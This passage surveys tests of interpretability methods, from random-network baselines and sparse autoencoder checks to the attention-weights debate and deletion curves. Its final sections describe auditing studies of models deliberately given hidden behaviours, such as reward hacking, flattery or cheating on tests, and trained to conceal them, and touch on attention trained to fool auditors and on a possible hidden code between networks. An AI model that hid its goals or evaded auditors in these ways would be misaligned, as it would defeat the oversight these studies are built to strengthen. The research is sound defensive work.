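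Descriptions of latents from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained networks, while scores with noise were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which the scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones, so the result doesn't hold everywhere.

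The high scores needn't be mistakes. A given word enters a random network as the same numbers each time, and the random layers transform them consistently, so an autoencoder can find a latent that does respond to that word. "Responds to this word" is then an accurate description, but it doesn't show that the network learned a concept. Heap and colleagues found that how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than the scores do. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things.

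### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A good description might also be little evidence that the autoencoder found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the autoencoder's own training matters by randomising parts of it and leaving the language model unchanged. Heap and colleagues had instead tested whether the language model's training matters.

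They started with artificial data for which they knew the true features. They made 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and built every activation from about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, some features were common and others very rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well may therefore have found nearly all of the true features or almost none.

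In real language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped autoencoders for comparison. The encoder is the half that decides when each latent is active, and the decoder is the half that gives each latent a direction in the space of activations. One baseline had a random encoder that never changed during training, and another had a random decoder that never changed. In the third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move a limited distance from its random starting point. The headline results were:

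| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines differ a lot in how random they are, which makes these numbers less damaging than they look. Most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, enough to give a direction a component of 0.6 along a new axis, so the decoder could still learn a good deal in training. The fully frozen versions did worse at editing facts, with scores of roughly 0.57 to 0.63. Only about 30% of the latents from the frozen encoder had an interpretability score above 0.7.

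The result for finding concepts is more damaging, because even the fully frozen decoder reached 0.70, the same as a fully trained autoencoder at that setting. This test selects the single latent that best separates, for example, positive reviews from negative ones, and with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match by luck. Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst had the same problem with 10,000 random numbers, but here the match may well hold up on new text, because a random mixture of real activations can carry real information. The latent would then be useful for detecting positive reviews without being a unit that the language model itself uses.

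Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that clearly beat the frozen versions would have better evidence behind it.

### A significance test for dead salmons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a conventional significance test for deciding how much better than random is good enough. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" spots in its brain. They had tested a huge number of spots without correcting for how many would look active by chance.

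The proposed test begins with a number for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. Researchers then run the same method on B randomised versions of the network and count how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value, roughly the chance of such a good score if only random computation were involved, is

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is about 0.048. With 100 random networks, it is about 0.01. The test avoids the problem with noise that Binder and colleagues raised because it compares how well each explanation fits its own network, so an uninformative explanation doesn't score better just for differing between networks.

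The paper applies the test to probes on BERT, an older language model, and compares them with probes on 100 random versions of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech and random layers preserve that information. BERT may also have learned something about sentiment, since the probes' advantage over random networks grew in the later layers and a larger test might confirm that advantage.

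In a third experiment, researchers probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers after them. A probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in location using the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained network's last layers did significantly better than the random ones. Because the embeddings were the same in both networks, this comparison isolates what the layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have shown whether training as a whole made a difference, so a p-value means little unless the researchers say what they randomised.

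The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample or the random seed, or on running many tests without correction, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a probe finds a concept in the activations, and the researchers report that the network computes it.

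Ordinary statistics can deal with the first, and randomised networks help a lot with the last, but they don't solve non-identifiability. Suppose two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. "A produces the output" fits the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does "B produces the output". Both explanations would easily pass a comparison with a random network. Researchers can show that each is incomplete only by intervening on the units, for example by forcing A on while the input is off. The output then comes on, which the B explanation fails to predict.

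A network with random weights is also the wrong control for a network trained to keep a probe from detecting anything. Comparing the two tests whether training made any difference, but the concern here is that the network learned the wrong thing. A better control is a network trained without the probe, or one trained to match a meaningless explanation.

### When the map is part of the network

All the saliency tests above assume that the network and the explanation method are separate. The researchers randomise the network, keep the method fixed, and check whether the map changes. If the map is part of the forward pass, randomising the weights changes both the network and the method.

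Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a network of this kind, the Hindered Transformer (HiT). An ordinary vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and mixes information between them, so that in later layers the activations for one patch reflect the whole picture. HiT largely prevents this mixing. Each layer adds a weighted contribution from every patch to a running total, which nothing else changes. The final score for "bird" is therefore the sum of a share from each patch, and these shares are the map. HiT is less accurate than a strong ordinary transformer of similar size, scoring 75.0% on the ImageNet photographs compared with 83.6%.

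Jeanneret and colleagues ran the weight-randomisation test on HiT. The correlations between the original maps and those from the randomised network fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

The test supports much less than that. Suppose three patches contribute 3, 1 and 0 to a bird score of 4, and with random weights they contribute −1, 2 and 0.5 to a score of 1.5. Each map correctly breaks down its own network's score, and would do so for any weights. The change in the map shows only that the two networks compute different sums. An unchanged map would have been more informative, because it would have meant that the picture and the architecture determined the map and learning hardly mattered. HiT's result counts against that possibility, but it can't show that the patch contributions mean what a viewer will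 take them to mean.

HiT's equations give a reason to doubt that its map shows how much each patch influences the score. The attention weights in a layer add up to 1, so a patch can affect the score by taking weight away from the others. For example, one layer might have two patches, a cow with a value of 4 and grass with a value of 0, each with a weight of 0.5. The score is 2, and the map gives 2 to the cow and 0 to the grass. Without the grass patch, the cow's weight would be 1 and the score would be 4. The grass halves the score, yet the map gives it no influence. A randomised HiT would have different numbers, but its map would miss this effect too.

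Randomisation could still be useful here if the researchers compared the maps with something outside the network. Jeanneret and colleagues report that on a set of bird photographs, the map's centre of mass fell inside the box drawn around the bird 93.4% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret alone because photographers usually put the bird near the middle, and a uniform map has its centre of mass exactly in the middle. Repeating the count for a HiT with random weights, or one trained on shuffled labels, would show how much of the 93.4% is due to learning. Testing whether the prediction depends on the explanation would still require changing the explanation and leaving the rest of the network as it was.

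## Swapping attention weights to see whether predictions change

A researcher can overwrite attention weights in the middle of a forward pass, let the rest of the network run as usual, and check whether the prediction changes. Several groups did this in 2019, when many people already interpreted the weights as explanations. Researchers still disagree about what the results mean.

### Two maps for one prediction

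In the networks at the centre of the debate, an encoder reads a text and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. The encoder is usually recurrent: it goes through the words in order, often in both directions, and carries information along, so the hidden state for one word also reflects the others. The attention layer gives each hidden state h_t a weight α_t. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network then computes the weighted sum

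h = Σ α_t h_t

and makes its prediction from h alone. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite the final score in the same form, as Σ α_t s_t, where s_t is the score the network would give if all the weight were on word t.

Suppose the words in the film review "slow, dull film" have scores of −2, −4 and 0, and a negative score means a bad review. With attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is −1.6 − 0.4 + 0 = −2. With weights of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the total is also −2, from −0.2 − 1.8 + 0. Going by the first set of weights, "slow" decided the score. The second set gives "slow" little weight and gives "film", which adds nothing to the score, as much weight as "dull".

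The weights have to satisfy only two equations: they must add up to 1 and give the right score. A three-word sentence therefore leaves one degree of freedom, and a 179-word review, the average length in the widely used IMDb dataset, leaves 177. The encoder can also make the weights irrelevant. If it has spread the negative sentiment of "dull" across the whole sentence, all three hidden states may have a score of −2, and then any weights that add up to 1 give −2.

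### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how often this happens in trained networks. Their tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

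"Attention is not Explanation" compared how attention weights rank the words in an input with the rankings from two other measures. One was the gradient, and the other was leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. For recurrent networks, the average τ ranged across datasets from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. Agreement with the gradient was much higher for a simple encoder that processes each word separately, with averages of 0.48 to 0.84.

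To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and left the hidden states alone. The typical change in the output was often tiny, even for texts where one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the difference they found was close to the mathematical maximum. In one scathing film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. The exception was discharge summaries that the network had classified as belonging to diabetic patients. Moving the weights did change those predictions, probably because only a few words in each summary indicate the diagnosis.

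Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They examined only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in one group of networks, which attended to whole sentences, 84–90% of documents kept the same decision after either removal.

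Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the decision flipped, which should happen early if the ranking puts the most important weights first. They compared the order given by the weights with the order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Many decisions flipped only after a large share of the weights had been removed. In networks with no encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention becomes a less reliable explanation when the encoder mixes information from different words.

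### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the poor correlations but not the argument from alternative weights, because no network had produced those weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention layer from the parts of the network that compute it and found new weights for each text separately, which gave them a lot of freedom in choosing them.

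Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. They retrained them with every attention weight fixed at the same value and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but by less than 0.01 on two sets of news and discussion posts. They argued that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so they dropped those two sets from the later tests.

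Retraining shows whether the task needs attention, but a particular network may still need its own weights. Tutek and Šnajder put equal weights into networks that were already trained. On one of the two dropped datasets, where the task is to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, F1 fell by 10 or 35 points out of 100, depending on the type of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained network lost less than one point on the same task. So a network can come to depend on weights that another network could do without, which matters because an auditor usually asks about one particular network.

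The next test used the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. Each row of the table gives that network's F1 score with weights from a different source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
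| Learned by the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights worked better than those the simple network learned itself, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. But the simple network's success with these weights doesn't show that the recurrent network relied on the words they highlight. The recurrent network had also processed the whole text before it assigned the weights, so they may contain some information about its prediction.

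The adversary in the last row comes from the final test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network on the whole dataset to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. It minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. On all four remaining datasets they found adversaries with about the same F1 as the original and clearly different attention, at least 0.4 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. For the short film reviews, attention could move almost as far as the scale allows at hardly any cost. On the other datasets the predictions began to suffer, and the alternatives were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. Some difference is also normal. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the ordinary network from eight random starting points, its attention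 for patients without diabetes varied a good deal.

The test therefore partly supports both sides. A real network can produce alternative weights, but they are harder to find and, except for anaemia, are poor guides for the simple network. Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the adversary is a fair test, because a network trained to copy the original's mistakes will probably pick up similar patterns in the data. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different attention for question answering and sentence inference. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that developers can also train a network's attention to look innocent to an auditor.

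### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation has to be the only one. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. They have a point, since a review may contain both "waste" and "boring", either of which would be enough to condemn the film. Jain and Wallace allow for such cases, though they would like the network to highlight every sufficient reason. But "was" isn't a sufficient reason, and if the prediction is the same whether the attention map highlights "waste" or "was", the prediction gives us no reason to believe the map that highlights "waste".

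Wiegreffe and Pinter add that uniqueness doesn't matter to someone who wants only a plausible explanation. But attention may not provide that either, unless developers train it to match human judgements. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared attention weights with the words people had highlighted to justify the same answers, and found only a loose match.

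A deeper disagreement is about whether causing an output is enough to explain it. Attention weights always help to cause the output, because they are in the formula that computes it. Suppose three judges mark a dive and the organisers take a weighted average. If all three judges give a 7, the result is 7 whatever the weights are. The weights were part of the calculation, but they don't explain why the diver got a 7 and not a 5. They would explain it only if different weights would have led to a different result. Jain and Wallace's swaps test whether different attention weights change the output, and for this purpose it doesn't matter that the network would never have produced the new weights itself.

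A heat map also implies that the weight at a position belongs to the word printed there. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at "was" may contain information from "waste". The map that highlights "was" could then accurately show which hidden states would support the prediction, but still mislead anyone who reads it as a list of words.

Tutek and Šnajder found signs of this mixing. In their ordinary networks, most words taken alone gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text, so reweighting them could change little. They then penalised the network when a hidden state drifted from the numbers that represent its own word. On the IMDb reviews, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 13 points without the penalty and by 43 with it, while the penalty made the unshuffled network only about one point worse. Extra layers had the opposite effect, and shuffling lowered the F1 of an ordinary three-layer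 network by only 1.4 points. The penalty makes the weights matter more and ties them more closely to words, and a faithful map needs both.

### Were the referees independent?

Jain and Wallace used the gradient and leave-one-out as referees for attention, while warning that neither is the ground truth.

For the simple encoder, the gradient depends partly on the attention weights it is used to check. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they computed the gradient, and in that network a word affects the output only through α_t h_t. Its gradient is therefore α_t multiplied by how strongly the output responds to h_t. This accounts for some of the high agreement (0.48 to 0.84).

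Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, proved a similar result for a transformer with one layer, this time letting the weights respond to the input. With a single set of attention weights, their formula comes down to

gradient for word t = α_t × (effect through the word's content + effect through its share of attention).

They also analysed LIME, a popular method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting outputs. For long texts, LIME's score for a word is roughly proportional to α_t s_t, minus the same product for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. The attention weight is thus a factor in the scores of both methods used to check it. If those scores agree with attention, this is weaker evidence than agreement between separate instruments such as OPERA and ICARUS, which measured the same neutrino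 beam.

The shared factor can't explain why agreement was so poor in recurrent networks, where the methods probably disagreed because they score different things. The gradient for "dull" includes its effect on the hidden state at "film", while attention scores the hidden states themselves. The low correlations are good evidence against reading attention weights as scores for words, the habit Jain and Wallace set out to test. Serrano and Smith's removals are better evidence about whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly.

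On all but one dataset, the two methods used to check attention agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either of them. But they aren't independent evidence either, because both change one word at a time and so share a weakness. If "waste" and "boring" are each enough for the model to label a film review negative, deleting either one barely changes the prediction, and both methods may rate both words as unimportant.

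Lopardo and colleagues still prefer the gradient and LIME to attention, for a reason that doesn't depend on an independent standard for judging explanations. A word adds α_t s_t to the score, but its attention weight is only α_t. Because α_t is never negative, it can't show whether a word counted for or against the answer. It can also be large for a word like "film" in the earlier example, whose s_t is zero. The proof covers one layer, and they warn that it may not hold for deeper networks.

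### Newer tests on transformers

People still use attention weights to debug and analyse models, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026). Most of those models are now transformers, which have many attention layers, each with several "heads" that compute their own weights in parallel.

*Why Attention Fails* (2025) runs a similar test with equal weights on transformers that forecast time series. On one standard dataset, the forecasting model PatchTST had an error of 0.404 with learned attention, 0.392 with equal weights, and 0.381 when each position attended only to itself. Learned attention had the highest error, so it wasn't necessary for the task. As with the hockey and baseball posts, the trained model may still depend on its attention weights.

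Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to improve the predictions of small language models (up to 3.2 billion weights) by increasing attention to function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. OPT-1.3B clearly used prepositions, since replacing them usually hurt its predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of all function tokens in every layer, which raised the attention these tokens received by 16–24%. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no reliable improvement. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of the information stored in their hidden states,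 and that the amount of attention they receive mostly describes what the model does.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A trained model may already give these words about the right amount of attention, in which case more would not help even if attention mattered a lot. The increase was also confirmed only for words five tokens back, while many of the null results concern longer distances. Dangal and Shakya also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main comparison suggests that it does. Attention falls less with distance in OPT-1.3B than in the smaller LLaMA model, and at 80 tokens OPT-1.3B picked the right name in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the LLaMA model.

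Removal tests can also mislead. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an error in existing code meant to switch off single heads in GPT-2. The code set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had mixed the heads together, so each "removal" deleted a bit of every head. When Huang corrected this, the new importance scores were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (0.057), and the two sets of top five heads did not overlap.

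With the corrected method, Huang chose five heads on half of the examples of a copying task and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the five cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for a random head. Huang also measured the effect on arithmetic to see whether it was specific to copying. The heads seemed to matter somewhat more for copying, but a larger rerun gave a p-value of 0.27 for the difference, so they may just be heads whose removal disrupts the model in general. Huang ranks such claims from correlation, to having some effect when removed, to playing a known part in the mechanism, and the evidence for these heads reaches only the second level.

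Whether attention passes a removal test can also depend on the kind of input. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, examined a detector for fake voices. The detector combines hand-designed acoustic measurements with 13 layers of WavLM, a large speech network, and its attention weights show how much it draws on each layer. Won removed the layers from the attention path one at a time and recorded how much the error rate rose. For replay attacks, where someone plays a recording of a real voice, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28, which is not distinguishable from zero with only 13 layers. The attention map was extremely stable, with a correlation of 0.99 between resampled versions, so stability does not guarantee that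 a map is faithful.

Thirteen layers of one trained detector are a small sample, and a rough 95% interval for the positive correlation runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Won's explanation is that attention is faithful where the detector benefits from what it attends to. Removing everything that came through the attention path raised the error on replays from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. The second result suggests another reading, that the detector used the attended information on synthetic speech and made more errors as a result. If it relied heavily on a layer that increased its errors, removing that layer would reduce the error, and Won's test would count this as evidence against the attention map, even though the map correctly showed what the detector used. Measuring how far the detector's scores move in either direction when a layer is removed would separate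 the two readings.

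## Removing inputs and planting known answers

Researchers can also remove part of a network's input without changing the network. If a map marks a patch of a photograph as important, covering that patch should change the output. This check uses the network's own output, so it doesn't need a second explanation method to agree with the first.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing a cow's head, the cow's body, grass and sky, and a network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9. A map ranks the patches in that order, from most to least important. To draw a deletion curve, researchers cover the patches one by one in the ranked order and record the probability each time. If the probability goes 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.30. If a map had the opposite ranking, researchers would cover the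 sky first, and the probability might go 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, for an area of 0.675. A lower area is better, because a faithful map ranks first the patches whose removal lowers the probability most.

An insertion curve starts with everything covered and uncovers the most important patches first. For the first map, the values are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The area under the curve is again 0.675, but here a larger area is better.

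The scores depend heavily on what replaces the removed patches. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even when the network is just a weighted sum. For example, if the output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b matters more, as gradient × input would indicate. But adding the same amount of noise to each input moves the output three times as far through a, so a matters more, as the plain gradient would indicate. Neither map is wrong, because setting a feature to zero and adding noise to it are different tests.

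The output may also drop because the covered picture is unlike anything the network saw in training. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score built up while the pictures were very unlike normal ones, so a map could do well by first uncovering whatever made the picture look normal soonest. Replacements that erased more information produced stranger pictures. Most replacements weren't neutral, since the network confidently named a class when shown only the replacement.

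Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement picture that sets the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off, but it makes the test depend on the network being tested. If developers retrain the network, they need a new replacement picture, and scores from before and after retraining are not strictly comparable.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. These are some of their deletion scores, with a random ranking for comparison:

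| How they removed patches | Random order | HiResCAM | GradCAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Hidden from attention | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method did clearly better than chance. The value used for black was far outside the range of any real scan, so a few such patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were. In the last row, the transformer's attention skips the removed patches, so no replacement value is needed, and all three maps easily beat the random order. Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the ranking of the best two methods changed, but those differences are within the margin of error. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, though a map can be faithful to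 a poor classifier.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids testing a network on covered pictures when it was trained only on uncovered ones. Researchers cover the top-ranked pixels in every training and test picture, train a new network on the result, and measure its accuracy. If the accuracy hardly falls, the covered pixels weren't needed for the task. By this test, several attribution methods were about as good as random rankings.

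ROAR takes a lot of computing time. Testing ten methods at five levels of removal requires 50 training runs, before any repeats. ROAR also tests a different network from the one that needed explaining. If the original relied on cows and the new one learns to rely on grass, accuracy stays high and the test counts against a map that correctly showed the original's reliance on cows. The same difference appeared between networks retrained with equal attention weights and trained networks that had equal weights forced on them.

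The shape of the covered area can also leak information, since a grey hole shaped like a cow is still recognizable as a cow. Later work found that filling holes with a fixed value can distort results, which led to ROAD, a variant that uses more natural-looking fillings.

### When the network has trained on masked inputs

Developers could avoid retraining by including partly covered pictures in the original training. If they cover patches at random, the network learns to handle gaps, but it also learns to work from whatever is left. When the cow is covered, the network may identify the picture from the grass just as confidently. A flat deletion curve then shows that the network can identify the picture without the cow, but it doesn't rule out that the network used the cow when it was visible.

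The score is worth much less if the explanation method chose the patches. Suppose developers reward a network for answering "cow" on whole photographs and for losing confidence when the patch that the map marks is grey. Let g be 1 if there is grass and m be 1 if the marked patch is grey. The network could learn

f = g(1 − m).

On a whole photograph m is 0, so the output depends only on the grass. The map marks the cow, and covering the cow takes the output from 1 to 0 in a single step, which is the best possible deletion score. Covering the sky changes nothing, so a comparison with a random covering order wouldn't expose the problem. If training never used horses as covers, replacing the cow with a horse would expose it, because the output would stay at 1.

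One existing method has a milder form of this overlap. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers that output a map along with each prediction. They trained the maps to imitate Kernel SHAP, which hides many random sets of patches and estimates each patch's contribution from the results. In 40 comparisons based on masking, including deletion and insertion scores, the maps beat random ones every time and matched or beat Kernel SHAP in 36. This is good evidence that the maps predict the effect of masking a patch. But their training targets also came from masking, so if masking misrepresents how the network treats whole photographs, the training and the test share the error.

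### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid these problems by building a network whose correct explanation they already know. The tests with pictures of an espresso joined to a baboon used this approach, as did the tests of sparse autoencoders on artificial features.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images, so that the networks verifiably relied on them. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know which shortcut to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in networks that didn't use it. A map can therefore seem much more informative to a user who already knows the answer than to a user who doesn't.

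Audits of language models hide the answer from the investigator for this reason. In a 2025 auditing game, three of four human teams discovered the objective that researchers had planted in a model. People can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the investigator. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the copies not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

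With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points, even though that training penalised only what the models wrote.

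A success rate like this depends on the investigator as well as the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of test cases, but the agent never connected them to the cheating. The planted behaviour may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model.

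### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic used a planted flaw to test its natural language autoencoders, the pairs of describing and rebuilding networks introduced earlier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a frozen target model and make two trainable copies: V, which describes an activation h, and R, which tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

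‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. R learns by ordinary error correction. V learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer R gets. The results are reported as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

At first V wrote nonsense, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking at that point. Training both copies on these guesses brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The method is outside the network it explains because the target model never changes. But V and R adapt to each other, so R's success is not an independent check on V.

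The misaligned model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the descriptions succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea connecting them.

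The improvement was limited. Most audits still failed, and the descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. The autoencoder had never trained on those documents, but both of its halves began as copies of the misaligned model, so their weights already held some knowledge of what the documents said.

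Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions with other methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a sum was 491, received 492 from a rigged calculator, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on its own earlier answer. A separate method, which traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features, gave the same result. In another test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote a couplet. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is better evidence than a good reconstruction, because the poem could easily have stayed the same.

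The researchers had no known answer for whether Claude privately suspects that it is being tested, so they made test prompts more realistic and pushed the activations towards or away from such a suspicion. The descriptions generally changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows some internal state tracks the difference between a test and normal use, but it doesn't show that the descriptions of that state are correct.

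### False and coded descriptions

Many of the descriptions' claims are false. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were supported, but only 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those giving details. These figures cover claims about the input, which people can check against the text, and claims about the model's reasoning may be more or less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes, to trust claims that recur at several points in a text, and to confirm them in other ways. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking single claims.

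V and R could also develop a code that means nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of a code. They still expect one to develop with enough training.

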